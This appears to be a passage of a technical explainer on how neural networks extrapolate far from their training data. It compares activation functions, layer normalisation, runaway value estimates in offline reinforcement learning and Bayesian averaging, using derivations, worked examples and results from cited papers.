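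None of these studies multiplies an input by ever larger factors. Hoffmann and Klein's disease model comes closer, because one of its inputs is the date, which keeps increasing after training ends. Users can't run the scaling test on a language model, because the model converts each word or word fragment into a vector from a fixed table. A researcher would have to scale those vectors inside the model.

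## How do other activation functions behave far from the data?

A ReLU unit grows without limit on one side, and that growth eventually drives a classifier's confidence to 100%. Units that level off, oscillate or fade to zero behave differently. In a network with one hidden layer, the output at distance t in direction v is

f(tv) = c + Σ aⱼ σ(t wⱼ·v + bⱼ),

where σ is the activation function, wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, aⱼ is its outgoing weight and c is the output bias. Unless wⱼ is perpendicular to v, the unit's total heads towards plus or minus infinity. The behaviour far away therefore depends on what σ does with very large positive and negative numbers.

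### Sigmoid and tanh

Tanh approaches 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones, while the sigmoid approaches 1 and 0. Each term of the sum therefore approaches a constant, which for tanh is aⱼ or −aⱼ depending on the sign of wⱼ·v. If wⱼ is perpendicular to v, the unit's total stays at bⱼ, so its term is already constant. The inputs to any later layers therefore converge, and because those layers are continuous, their outputs converge too. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) use this argument in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* to prove that a tanh network of any depth approaches a constant along every ray from the origin.

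A single saturating layer is enough to stop a network's output from growing without limit far from the data. If ReLU layers come before it, the weighted sums entering it eventually change linearly with distance, so each of its units either saturates or stays constant. Only a skip connection around the layer could carry the growth past it.

The constant depends on the direction. With two inputs and n tanh units in the first layer, the lines where wⱼ·v changes sign cut the plane into at most 2n sectors, and all rays inside a sector have the same limit. Two sectors can have very different limits, so this behavior differs from the drift towards a single default that Kang and colleagues observed.

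The logits of such a classifier stay finite, so its confidence stays below 100% but can get very close. Suppose the last hidden layer has 100 tanh units, and each unit's outgoing weights to two classes differ by 0.1. The gap between the two logits can then reach 10, which gives a confidence of 99.995%.

In simple cases, confidence far from the data is unlikely to be low. The earlier example has a class B point at −1 and a class A point at 1. If the gap between the logits is c·tanh(x), confidence at the two points reaches 99% when c is 6.03, and confidence far away then approaches 99.8%. Longer training raises c, which raises this limit.

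In regression, a sigmoid network can level off far from the last training value. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with 64 sigmoid units. The target is 9 at both edges, but the network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. It overshot because a network that fits the parabola well is still rising with a slope of about 6 at the edge, and it keeps rising until its units saturate. The two plateaus differ because different units contribute to each.

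The sigmoid network's prediction is bounded, but its error is not, although Rocha and colleagues describe it as bounded. At x = 10 the target is 100, so a sigmoid network that levels off at 20 is off by 80. A ReLU network that continues along the tangent 6x − 9 predicts 51 and is off by 49. Beyond about x = 5 the sigmoid network has the larger error, and the difference keeps growing.

A plateau is right if the target also levels off. Xu and colleagues trained tanh networks on sums of tanh functions, with one or eight inputs between −100 and 100, and tested them out to 200. The networks extrapolated these targets well but failed on the other targets they tried. This test was easy because tanh is within half a percent of its limits beyond ±3, so about 97% of the training range for each input was already flat. Xu and colleagues add that the training range has to be wide. Between −0.5 and 0.5,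 tanh(x) differs from x by at most 0.04, so data from that range give little evidence of a plateau.

### GELU and Swish

GELU is the function xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Swish uses the sigmoid instead of Φ. Both are standard in transformers. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.17, and the difference shrinks to 0.004 at x = 3 and about one millionth at x = 5.

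The final slopes are therefore the same as in a ReLU network. Suppose the input to a GELU unit approaches the line st + b as t grows. The unit's output approaches the same line if s is positive, zero if s is negative, and the constant GELU(b) if s is zero. The inputs to the next layer then also approach straight lines, so the argument works at any depth. The final slope along v equals the output at v of a ReLU network with the same weights and no biases.

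Ziyin and colleagues note that their proof of the ReLU limit extends to Swish, leaky ReLU and other activations with the same tails. A GELU network approaches its line without reaching it, whereas a finite ReLU network does reach its line. This difference doesn't affect the softmax, so confidence approaches 100% under the same condition as for ReLU.

A single GELU unit is flat on one side, so one might expect a GELU network to level off on one side too. Two units with input weights of 1 and −1 show why it usually doesn't. Their sum is

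xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1),

which approaches |x| on both sides. The same is true of ReLU, where the sum is exactly |x|.

Rocha and colleagues confirmed this with a network of 64 GELU units trained on the same parabola. Thirty-four units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The network's final slopes were +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the parabola's slopes of 6 and −6 at the edges of the data. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

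They then trained 15 networks with 4 to 128 units, and 14 of them diverged on both sides. The other network ended up with all its input weights positive, so its output returned to the bias on the left. It also fitted the data worst among the networks of its size. The experiment is small, with one input, one target and one hidden layer. It mainly shows that the final slopes are not zero in practice, while the general result comes from the derivation.

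### Quadratic units

An activation of x² makes the output a polynomial in the distance t. With one hidden layer, the leading term is t² Σ aⱼ(wⱼ·v)², so the gaps between logits usually grow with the square of the distance, and confidence approaches 100% even faster than with ReLU. The leading term is the same for v and −v, so the network usually predicts the same class far out in both directions along a line through the origin.

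Xu and colleagues trained networks with quadratic activations on quadratic functions of one or eight inputs between −1 and 1, then tested them between −5 and 5. Networks with one hidden layer extrapolated well, but networks with three did not, even though the activation matched the target. Each hidden layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so three layers can produce terms up to x⁸. A leftover term of 0.001x⁸ changes the output by at most 0.001 on the training data, but it adds about 391 at x = 5, where x² is only 25.

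### Sine units

A sine unit keeps oscillating between −1 and 1 as its input grows. In a network with one hidden layer, the output therefore stays within Σ|aⱼ| of the output bias, where the aⱼ are the output weights, and it keeps oscillating along almost every ray. If the frequencies don't share a common period, the output is not periodic, but it keeps returning arbitrarily close to every value it has taken before. Deeper sine networks also return arbitrarily close to earlier values, because their later layers are continuous functions of the first layer's oscillations.

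So a sine classifier never becomes completely certain, but it keeps returning to the confidence it has on the training data. In the two-point example, a logit gap of 5.46·sin(x) gives 99% confidence at both points. At any distance from the data, about 74% of inputs then receive more than 90% confidence, and the predicted class alternates as x increases. At x = 100, the classifier assigns class B a probability of 94%.

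Sine units are also hard to train. Ziyin and colleagues attribute this to the many local minima, since shifting a unit's total by 2π leaves its output unchanged, and to the fact that a gradient only describes the immediate surroundings of the current weights. Take a single unit sin(wx), with data from the function sin(x) spread evenly between −L and L. If δ is the error in the frequency, the mean squared error is roughly

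1 − sin(δL)/(δL).

Gradient descent reaches the right frequency only if it starts in the central dip of this curve, where δ is smaller than about 4.5/L. With data between −100 and 100, the starting frequency has to be within about 0.045 of the correct one. Data over a wider range determine the frequency more precisely but make it harder for gradient descent to find.

Xu and colleagues used this same range in their cosine experiments, where the target was cos(2πx) or a sum of two such terms. A single unit would have had to start within 0.7% of the right frequency, although a wide network has many units and some may start close enough. The cosine networks extrapolated well when training succeeded. Xu and colleagues tested only one or two inputs because the networks were hard to optimise. They also left out every network whose mean absolute percentage error on the training data was at least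 100%, which is the error from always predicting zero.

A 2026 experiment by Rocha and colleagues shows that a sine network can fit its training data well and still extrapolate poorly. The target was sin(x² + y²), with 1,200 training points between 1 and 2.2 from the origin and test points between 2.2 and 4. Across several settings, a sine network reached a training loss of 2.5 to 46 millionths, compared with 290 millionths for a ReLU network. On the test points, its error was 1.10 to 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network. The target stays between −1 and 1, so always predicting zero would have given a lower error than either network. One of the best-fitting sine networks was also among the worst at extrapolating.

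The sine units only partly match this target, although Rocha and colleagues say that they match it. The target is periodic in x² + y², not in x or y, so its waves get shorter with distance from the origin. Sine units in the first layer have fixed frequencies, so they can't continue this pattern.

### Snake

Ziyin and colleagues proposed an activation that combines a sine wave with a straight line and called it Snake:

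x + sin²(ax)/a.

The Snake activation function is x + sin²(ax)/a, where the constant a sets the frequency. Its slope is 1 + sin(2ax), which lies between 0 and 2, so the function never decreases. "Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It" argues that this makes Snake easier to optimise than a plain sine. In image classification on CIFAR-10, Snake was about as accurate as ReLU.

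Each Snake unit returns its input plus an amount between 0 and 1/a. The next layer therefore receives a linear function of the original input plus a bounded oscillation, and so does every layer after it. For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, this gives

f(tv) = t W_L⋯W₁v + a bounded remainder.

Far from the data, a Snake classifier behaves like a linear classifier with some ripple. Its confidence approaches 100% on almost every ray, and the class with the largest final slope along v has the smallest along −v. The linear part of Snake helps with training but also causes this high confidence, which a pure sine network avoids.

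Weights can cancel Snake's linear part. Two units with input weights 1 and −1 and equal outgoing weights add up to 2sin²(ax)/a, which has no trend. Ziyin and colleagues use such pairs to prove their universal extrapolation theorem, which states that Snake networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous periodic function at every x as the width grows. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable weights. The cancellation also has to be exact, because a leftover slope of 0.01 shifts the prediction by 10 at a distance of 1,000.

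The experiments by Ziyin and colleagues are encouraging but mostly informal:

- **Island temperature.** A network with two hidden layers learned weekly temperatures on Minamitorishima, an island south of Tokyo, and continued them with the right yearly period. ReLU and tanh networks failed to fit even the training data.
- **Body temperature.** One person provided 25 measurements over ten days. Twenty days later, the ReLU and tanh networks predicted more than 39 °C, while the Snake network stayed within the normal range. It also placed the daily minimum near 4 a.m., a time with no measurements. There was no test set.
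- **Share prices.** Networks learned the Wilshire 5000, an index of the US stock market, up to January 2020. On the following four months, Snake had the lowest mean squared error, 0.0089 compared with 0.0113 for ReLU and 0.0236 for sine.

The last test covers a single four-month period that included a crash. The Snake network also predicted a long recession that would end around early 2022, but US share prices reached record highs later in 2020 and kept rising through 2021.

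*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) followed the original set-up and training with 128 Snake units but could not generally reproduce the results the method promised. Training often pushed the frequency as high as possible and missed the solution that the theorem relies on. When the frequency was trainable, the networks failed to learn even the Snake function itself. Ziyin and colleagues recommend values of *a* between 5 and 50 for periodic tasks and about 0.5 otherwise, so the user has to know in advance whether the target is periodic.

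### Stationary kernels

A single sine network keeps oscillating, but an average over infinitely many of them can level off. Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, study networks with random weights before training. Such networks define a prior, which is a probability distribution over functions before any data are seen. The kernel k(x, x′) now denotes the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ under this prior. A kernel is stationary if it depends only on the difference x − x′, so shifting both inputs by the same amount doesn't change it. For ReLU, this kernel is not stationary, because the output variance grows with the input's norm.

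Periodic units give a stationary kernel if the bias is equally likely to take any value over a full period. Take one input and the activation √2·sin(wx + b), with b uniform between −π and π. The product of the outputs at x and x′ is

2 sin(wx + b) sin(wx′ + b) = cos(w(x − x′)) − cos(w(x + x′) + 2b).

The second cosine averages to zero over b, which leaves

k(x, x′) = E[cos(w(x − x′))],

where E is the average over the random weight w. If w has a standard normal distribution, this is exp(−(x − x′)²/2). If w has a Student-t distribution, it is a Matérn kernel, a family widely used in spatial statistics. Meronen and colleagues show that triangle waves and a periodic version of ReLU give approximately the same kernels.

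In the limit of infinite width the prior becomes a Gaussian process, in which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly normal. Once data arrive, the average prediction is again a weighted sum of the kernels k(x, xᵢ). With the two examples f(−1) = −1 and f(1) = 1 and the kernel above, it is

f(t) = 1.157[exp(−(t − 1)²/2) − exp(−(t + 1)²/2)].

This gives 0.69 at t = 2 and 0.0004 at t = 5, whereas the ReLU network in the NTK regime predicted 3.45 at t = 5. The standard deviation is zero at the two examples, 0.79 at t = 2 and almost 1 at t = 5, which is its value before any data. Meronen and colleagues call this reversion to the prior. In a classifier whose prior is the same for all K classes, the average probability of each class returns to 1/K.

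Stationarity alone doesn't guarantee the reversion they attribute to it. If the frequency w can only be 1 or −1, the kernel is cos(x − x′), which is stationary but doesn't decay as the inputs move apart. The frequencies have to be spread over a continuous range so that the waves cancel at long distances. If a finite network draws its frequencies at random and then keeps them fixed, the cancellation is incomplete. With 30 units, the similarity between distant inputs fluctuates around zero with a typical size of 0.13.

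Some earlier activation functions produced kernels that were only locally stationary, meaning a stationary kernel multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero away from the origin. The average prediction and its standard deviation then both return to zero. In regression, the model therefore predicts an arbitrary default value with almost no uncertainty.

Meronen and colleagues tested periodic units on images by changing only the last hidden layer and its prior. They trained networks on upright MNIST digits and then tested them on rotated ones. All the models lost similar amounts of accuracy, but the ReLU model stayed overconfident, while the locally and globally stationary models became less confident. When trained on CIFAR-10, every model distinguished unfamiliar images to some extent. By one measure of uncertainty, the ReLU model was more uncertain about CIFAR-100 than about house numbers,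 although CIFAR-100 looks more like the training data.

These image models are stationary in the features that reach the last hidden layer, not in the pixels. If the earlier layers map an unfamiliar image to nearly the same features as a familiar one, the model makes similar predictions for both, however different the images look.

Meronen and colleagues report that networks with periodic activation functions were harder to optimise and that approximate Bayesian methods worked less well on them. Two common methods often misjudged the uncertainty about the biases, which is a serious weakness because the derivation depends on averaging over them. As a result, the networks needed many hidden units. With a slower but more accurate sampling method, 30 units were enough on a small two-dimensional problem.

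### Radial basis functions

The Gaussian units that Kramer preferred compute exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), where xₗ is the unit's centre and the constant γ sets how quickly the output falls with distance from the centre. Since every unit's output falls to zero along any ray, the network's output approaches its bias.

Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues says how far away is far enough. They consider a classifier with a centre at every training input xₗ and no output biases, so the logit of class k is

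f_k(x) = Σₗ α_kl exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²).

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all centres, and let α be the largest of these sums. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε)),

every class has a probability within ε of 1/K.

The proof bounds the gap between two logits. No exponential in the sum exceeds exp(−γr²), so the gap between any two logits is at most α·exp(−γr²). The condition on r makes this at most log(1 + Kε). The probability of class k is

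P(k) = 1 / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x) − f_k(x)),

and each of the K terms in the sum now lies between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε. Hence P(k) is at most (1 + Kε)/K, which equals 1/K + ε. It is at least 1/(K(1 + Kε)). Since (1 − Kε)(1 + Kε) never exceeds 1, this is at least (1 − Kε)/K, or 1/K − ε.

For example, take γ = 1, α = 100, K = 10 and ε = 0.01. Then log(1.1) = 0.0953, the ratio is 1,049 and its logarithm is 6.96, so the required distance is √6.96 = 2.64. Beyond that distance, every class has a probability between 9% and 11%. The distance depends more on the width of the curves than on the size of the weights. Lowering γ to 0.01 increases it tenfold to 26.4, while raising α to 10,000 instead increases it only to 3.40.

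The theorem uses the distance from the nearest training input, not from the origin, so it can also apply to strange images with valid pixel values, depending on γ. With γ = 0.03 and the other values unchanged, the required distance is 15.2. An all-black image is about 9 away from a typical MNIST digit, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. A larger γ would shrink the uncovered region, but it would also lower the classifier's confidence on new digits that differ somewhat from all the training examples.

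The lack of output biases also matters, because with biases, the probabilities far from the data approach the softmax of the biases, which may strongly favour one class. If each bias is the logarithm of the class's frequency in the training data, the probabilities approach those frequencies, which are the best constant prediction under cross-entropy.

Hein and colleagues describe achieving a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem. Some later methods address it by adding a density model, which estimates how common an input is.

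The limits for networks without layer normalisation are:

| Activation | Output along a ray | Confidence far away |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Becomes a straight line | Approaches 100% on almost every ray, unless a whole layer is inactive |
| GELU, Swish | Approaches a straight line | As for ReLU |
| Sigmoid, tanh | Approaches a constant that depends on the direction | Below 100%, but can be very high |
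| Quadratic | Polynomial whose degree doubles with each hidden layer | Usually approaches 100% |
| Sine, cosine | Bounded, keeps oscillating | Keeps varying, and returns close to its values on the training data |
| Sine, averaged over an infinitely wide Bayesian network with a continuous range of frequencies | Returns to the prior | 1/K if the prior treats the classes alike |
| Snake | Straight line plus a bounded oscillation | Approaches 100% on almost every ray |
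| Gaussian radial basis function | Approaches the output bias | 1/K if there are no output biases |

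## Does layer normalisation keep predictions bounded?

Tanh and the sigmoid keep a network's output bounded because each unit levels off. Layer normalisation has a similar effect on a whole layer at once, even if the units themselves are ReLUs. In a layer with m units, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the totals z₁ to z_m and replaces each total with

(zⱼ − μ)/σ.

The squares of the normalised totals add up to m, so the vector of these totals has length √m for every input. Engineers usually add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, then multiply each entry by a learned scale and add a learned shift. The scale and shift are the same for every input, so they don't make the output grow with the input.

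Far along a ray, the totals entering the normalisation have the form st + c, where s lists their slopes and c their intercepts. Unless all the slopes are equal, the standard deviation of the totals grows in proportion to t, and dividing by it cancels their growth. If the slopes are equal, subtracting the mean cancels the growth. Either way, the normalised totals approach constants, and so does the output. These constants depend on the ray's direction, as the limits of a tanh network do.

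For a network whose output layer directly follows a normalised ReLU layer, the bound is simple. The ReLU can only shorten the vector, so without the learned scale and shift

|f(x)| ≤ √m‖w‖ + |b|,

where w and b are the output weights and bias. With 128 units and output weights of 0.1, the output can never be more than 12.8 away from the bias. This holds for any fixed weights, however the network was trained. As with a saturating layer, though, no skip connection may bypass the normalisation.

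With layer normalisation, the network's output barely changes with distance far out on a ray, which is a drawback when distance matters. For example, sensor readings of 1,000 and 2,000 there give almost the same output.

### The effect on the kernel

The simple bound on the outputs depends on the learned weights, so we can't calculate it before training. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne derive a bound from the training data instead. They study networks in the NTK regime trained to convergence with squared loss, and average the prediction over the random initial weights, which gives the kernel regression f(x) = Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ).

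They prove in Theorem 3.1 that, for fully connected networks with ReLU or similar activations and no layer normalisation, some finite training set makes the average prediction unbounded. A single training example is enough. With the label 1 at x = 1, the one-hidden-layer kernel from earlier gives the prediction K(x, 1)/K(1, 1), which has a final slope of 0.455 and so grows without bound.

The published proof uses training inputs that all lie at acute angles to one another, so that every kernel value eventually grows. However, it doesn't account for the possibility that the contributions of different examples cancel. For instance, two examples at x = 1 and x = 2 can have labels that make the final slope exactly zero. The theorem still holds because it only claims that some training set causes growth, and most sets do, since only exact cancellation prevents it.

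One layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps K(x, x) below some constant C for every input (Theorem 3.2). K(x, x) is the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, so the output's sensitivity to the weights stays bounded however large the input is. Layers after the normalisation receive activations of a fixed size. If the activations entering an earlier layer become 1,000 times larger, a small change to a weight changes a unit's weighted sum 1,000 times as much, but the normalisation divides by a standard deviation that is also about 1,000 times larger, which roughly cancels the increase.

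If the normalisation directly follows the first linear layer, the kernel depends only on the angle θ between the extended inputs. The appendix of the paper reaches this result through a faulty approximation, which removes nearly all of the gradient passing back through the normalisation. A correct calculation removes only two directions out of m and leads to the same conclusion. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, the kernel changes from ‖x̂‖ ‖x̂′‖ κ(cos θ) to

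K(x, x′) = κ(cos θ),

so K(x, x) is 2 everywhere.

In the earlier example with f(−1) = −1 and f(1) = 1, this multiplies the prediction at t by √2/√(t² + 1):

| t | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation | Line through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.45 | 0.96 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.43 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 100 | 59.95 | 0.85 | 100 |

The normalised network's predictions level off at 0.84. If the true relationship is f(x) = x, its error is larger at every distance than that of the network whose predictions grow without limit.

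### The bound and its misprint

A bounded kernel gives a bounded prediction. As before, write f(x) = φ(x) · β, where φ(x) is the list of gradient entries and β is the smallest set of coefficients that fits the n training examples. The prediction can't exceed the product of the two lengths:

- The length of φ(x) is √K(x, x), which is at most √C.
- The squared length of β is yᵀK⁻¹y, where y lists the labels and K is the kernel matrix of the training inputs. This is at most ‖y‖²/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix, and ‖y‖² is at most n·max|y|².

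Together they give

|f(x)| ≤ √(C·n/λ_min) · max|y|.

The preprint states this result as Theorem 3.3 but prints the bound as n·√(C·max|y|/λ_min). This bound is wrong, because multiplying every label by 100 multiplies the prediction by 100 but the printed bound by only 10. For example, with a single training example labelled 100 in the one-layer case above, C equals λ_min, so the printed bound is 10, but the network predicts 100 at that example. The proof replaces ‖y‖ with √(n·max|y|) instead of √n·max|y|, and it drops a square in another step. The NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* contains no formula and claims only that the output stays bounded, which the corrected derivation confirms.

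In the two-point example, C is 2 and λ_min is 1.68, so the corrected bound is 1.54, while the prediction peaks at about 1.05. The bound can be much looser when the kernel barely distinguishes two training inputs. For inputs of 100 and 200 with labels 0 and 1, λ_min is 0.0016 and the bound rises to 50. Ziomek and colleagues note that the bound describes the worst case and may not be tight. The bound also applies to the average over random initialisations, so a single network can exceed it.

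The theorem doesn't depend on the exact shape of the ReLU. An extended version covers networks that use GELU or Swish, and many other architectures, including ones with attention, if they begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation.

### Weights that postpone the levelling off

This guarantee depends on training, because Proposition 3.4 shows that no single bound holds for all weights that minimise the training loss, even with layer normalisation. The proof adds two units with very large biases of opposite sign to the normalised layer. These biases dominate the standard deviation, so it hardly changes between training inputs. Normalisation then acts like division by a constant, which the next layer can undo by multiplying by that constant.

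In the simplest version, the output for an input x is

x/√(1 + ε²x²),

where a small ε corresponds to large biases. With ε = 0.001, the output at x = 3 is 2.99999, so on training data between −3 and 3 the network is almost indistinguishable from f(x) = x. It still returns 707 at x = 1,000 and levels off at 1,000. Making ε smaller moves the plateau as far out as we like.

The proposition shows that fitting the data doesn't determine how high the plateau is. It doesn't contradict the simple bound from the output weights, because each of these networks is bounded. In the NTK regime, gradient descent starts with biases of ordinary size and barely changes them, which rules these solutions out. Nobody has proved the same for ordinary finite networks, whose weights can change much more.

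### Tests on finite networks

Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, with five random initialisations for each. Networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off. Placing the normalisation before the first hidden layer, the last or both made little difference. Only the unnormalised networks extrapolated the straight line correctly.

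A test on proteins gave layer normalisation a clearer advantage. The networks predicted a measure of structural difference from nine physical and chemical features. The training set contained 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. The other 10% served as familiar test data, and about 1,100 larger proteins served as unfamiliar data. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, over ten runs:

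| Method | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The unnormalised networks made more extreme predictions, and their errors rose fastest with surface area. But boundedness can't be the whole explanation. XGBoost adds up constants stored in decision trees, so its predictions are bounded too, and it did worst on the larger proteins.

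In the other realistic test, the networks estimated people's ages from photographs. The dataset has over 20,000 faces with five ethnicity labels. The researchers trained the networks on four of these groups and tested them on the fifth, "Others". A pretrained image network supplied the features, and only the layers after it varied. Over 250 runs, R² on the unfamiliar group averaged 0.47 with layer normalisation before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with it before every hidden layer. Networks without layer normalisation did clearly worse on this group but about as well on the familiar groups. The test inputs were ordinary photographs without huge norms, so the result shows a practical benefit but doesn't test the theorem's claim about distant inputs.

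### Runaway value estimates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning provides a stronger reason to limit extrapolation, because there a network's own extrapolated outputs become its training targets. A critic network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if an agent takes action a in state s. A discount factor γ, often 0.99, reduces the weight of later rewards. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

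r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent would now choose there. If the data are recordings of past behaviour, a′ may be an action that nobody tried. The agent prefers actions with high estimates, so it tends to select overestimated ones, and without new experience nothing corrects them.

The kernel shows when this gets out of control. Write x for the recorded pair (s, a), x* for the pair (s′, a′), and δ for the difference between the target and the current estimate. A small training step of size η raises Q(x) by ηK(x, x)δ and Q(x*) by ηK(x*, x)δ. The difference δ therefore changes by

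η[γK(x*, x) − K(x, x)]δ.

If γK(x*, x) is larger than K(x, x), every step moves the target further than the estimate, and both diverge. For the one-layer ReLU kernel with x = 1 and x* = 3, K(x*, x) is 7.46 and K(x, x) is 4, so the estimates diverge when γ = 0.99. With layer normalisation the values are 1.67 and 2, and δ shrinks to zero. If the normalisation follows the first linear layer, δ shrinks to zero for any pair of inputs, because K(x, x) is then the same for every input and K(x*, x), which can't exceed √(K(x*, x*)·K(x, x)), can't exceed K(x, x). With many recorded transitions the errors interact, so this argument doesn't guarantee convergence in general.

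*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) recommends layer normalisation in the critic. It uses the fact that the output weights then bound the critic's predictions, even for unseen actions. The method doesn't explicitly force the agent to stay close to the recorded behaviour, so the agent can still explore. In a demonstration with a two-layer ReLU network, layer normalisation prevented extreme predictions outside the training data.

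*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) tested the effect on simulated robots, using only 10% or 50% of the usual data to make divergence more likely. The researchers started with a basic algorithm, DDPG, and added three safeguards in turn: computing targets from a slowly updated copy of the critic, training two critics and using the lower estimate, and layer normalisation. The first two helped prevent divergence, and layer normalisation suppressed it further and significantly improved performance. Layer normalisation was always added last, so this comparison doesn't show how well it works alone.

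*Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) repeats this reasoning, arguing that with layer normalisation, estimates for unseen actions are unlikely to go far beyond the values observed in the data. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the bound. The output weights may allow values well above any observed, and they can grow during training, which raises the bound.

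Bounding the estimates also doesn't make them correct. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, no true value exceeds 100. A critic that stays within this limit can still assign 90 to an untried action worth 10, and the agent will choose it over a familiar action worth 80.

### Bounded logits and high confidence

In a classifier, the same problem shows up as overconfidence. The earlier two-point classifier, with class B at −1 and class A at 1, is trained with a fixed kernel until its confidence at both points reaches 99%. With layer normalisation, the gap between the logits falls from 4.6 at the class A example to 3.86 far to the right, so the probability of class A is still 97.9% at x = 1,000 and at every larger input. Layer normalisation keeps confidence from reaching 100%, but it makes almost no practical difference here.

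Layer normalisation also makes distant inputs harder to detect, because they no longer produce unusually large logit gaps. In this example, the gap is smaller far from the training data than at the training examples.

This is relevant to current systems because many use transformers. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) describes layer normalisation as especially popular in transformers, and Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, call layer-wise normalisation an essential component of virtually all large transformer-based models. Many transformers normalise the input of each attention or feedforward block but add the block's output to an unnormalised running total. That total can grow, so these normalisations don't bound the model's output. Most large language models also apply a final normalisation just before the output layer,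 which does bound the output. Some use a variant that doesn't subtract the mean but fixes the vector's length in the same way.

This limit is far too high to prevent near-certainty. GPT-2 XL, one of the models Baroni and colleagues studied, has 1,600 numbers in its final vector, so the normalised vector has length 40 before the learned scale and shift. If the output weights of two words differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can reach 40, which gives the less likely word a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷.

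The limit also changes during training. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) report that the output logits of large language models often diverge late in pretraining. They trace this to the geometry of the output weights, which come after the final normalisation, and propose centring those weights to suppress the divergence.

The bound matters less for a language model that reads only text than for a network that reads sensor data. The language model's input vectors come from a fixed table and its context has a maximum length, so its logits would be bounded even without layer normalisation. Its inputs are more likely to leave the training range by being longer than the training sequences. Li, Boduljak and Zhou, in *Layer Normalization Improves Length Generalization*, found that attention outputs vary less as sequences get longer,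 even in frontier models. This is the opposite of the growth along a ray, and it probably happens because attention averages over more positions. The paper proposes layer normalisation as a remedy here too, since it can rescale activations that are too small as well as too large.

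## Does averaging over many possible weights restore uncertainty?

Training normally ends with one setting of the weights, although many others fit the same data about as well. These alternatives agree near the training examples, where the loss constrains them, but they can disagree far away. A Bayesian neural network makes use of this disagreement. It replaces the single setting with a probability distribution q over weights and averages the class probabilities of all the resulting networks. For two classes, this gives

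P(A) = ∫ σ(f_w(x)) q(w) dw,

where f_w(x) is the logit of class A minus the logit of class B under the weights w, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Ideally q is the posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well and were plausible beforehand. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers often use a Gaussian instead. The Laplace approximation centres this Gaussian on the trained weights and takes its spread from the curvature of the loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, that weight gets a small variance. The method works on any trained network without retraining.

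### The averaged confidence

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) treats the logit gap f as linear in the weights near their trained values. A Gaussian over the weights then makes f Gaussian, with mean m and variance v. The average of σ(f) has no closed form, but σ(t) is close to Φ(λt), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and λ² = π/8, which gives both curves a slope of ¼ at zero.

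The average of Φ(λf) is easy to find. It is the probability that an independent standard normal variable Z is smaller than λf. The difference Z − λf is normal with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²v, so this probability is Φ(λm/√(1 + λ²v)). Changing back from Φ to σ gives

P(A) ≈ σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)).

Averaging therefore acts like temperature scaling with a temperature of √(1 + πv/8), which is higher where the networks' outputs differ more. It leaves the sign of m unchanged, so a two-class classifier keeps the same decision boundary and accuracy.

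Far along a ray, a ReLU network's logit gap changes linearly with the distance δ. A small change in the weights changes the slope, so the disagreement between networks also grows in proportion to δ, and its variance grows like δ². If m = aδ and v = b²δ², the confidence approaches

σ(√(8/π)·a/b) = σ(1.596·a/b).

This is always below 100%, but it can be very close:

| Distance δ | One network, gap δ | m = δ, v = δ² | m = 4δ, v = δ²/4 | m = δ, v = δ³ |
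|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.0% | 97.8% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 82.9% | 99.9995% | 62.3% |
| 100 | above 99.9999% | 83.1% | 99.9997% | 54.0% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9999% | 83.1% | 99.9997% | 51.3% |

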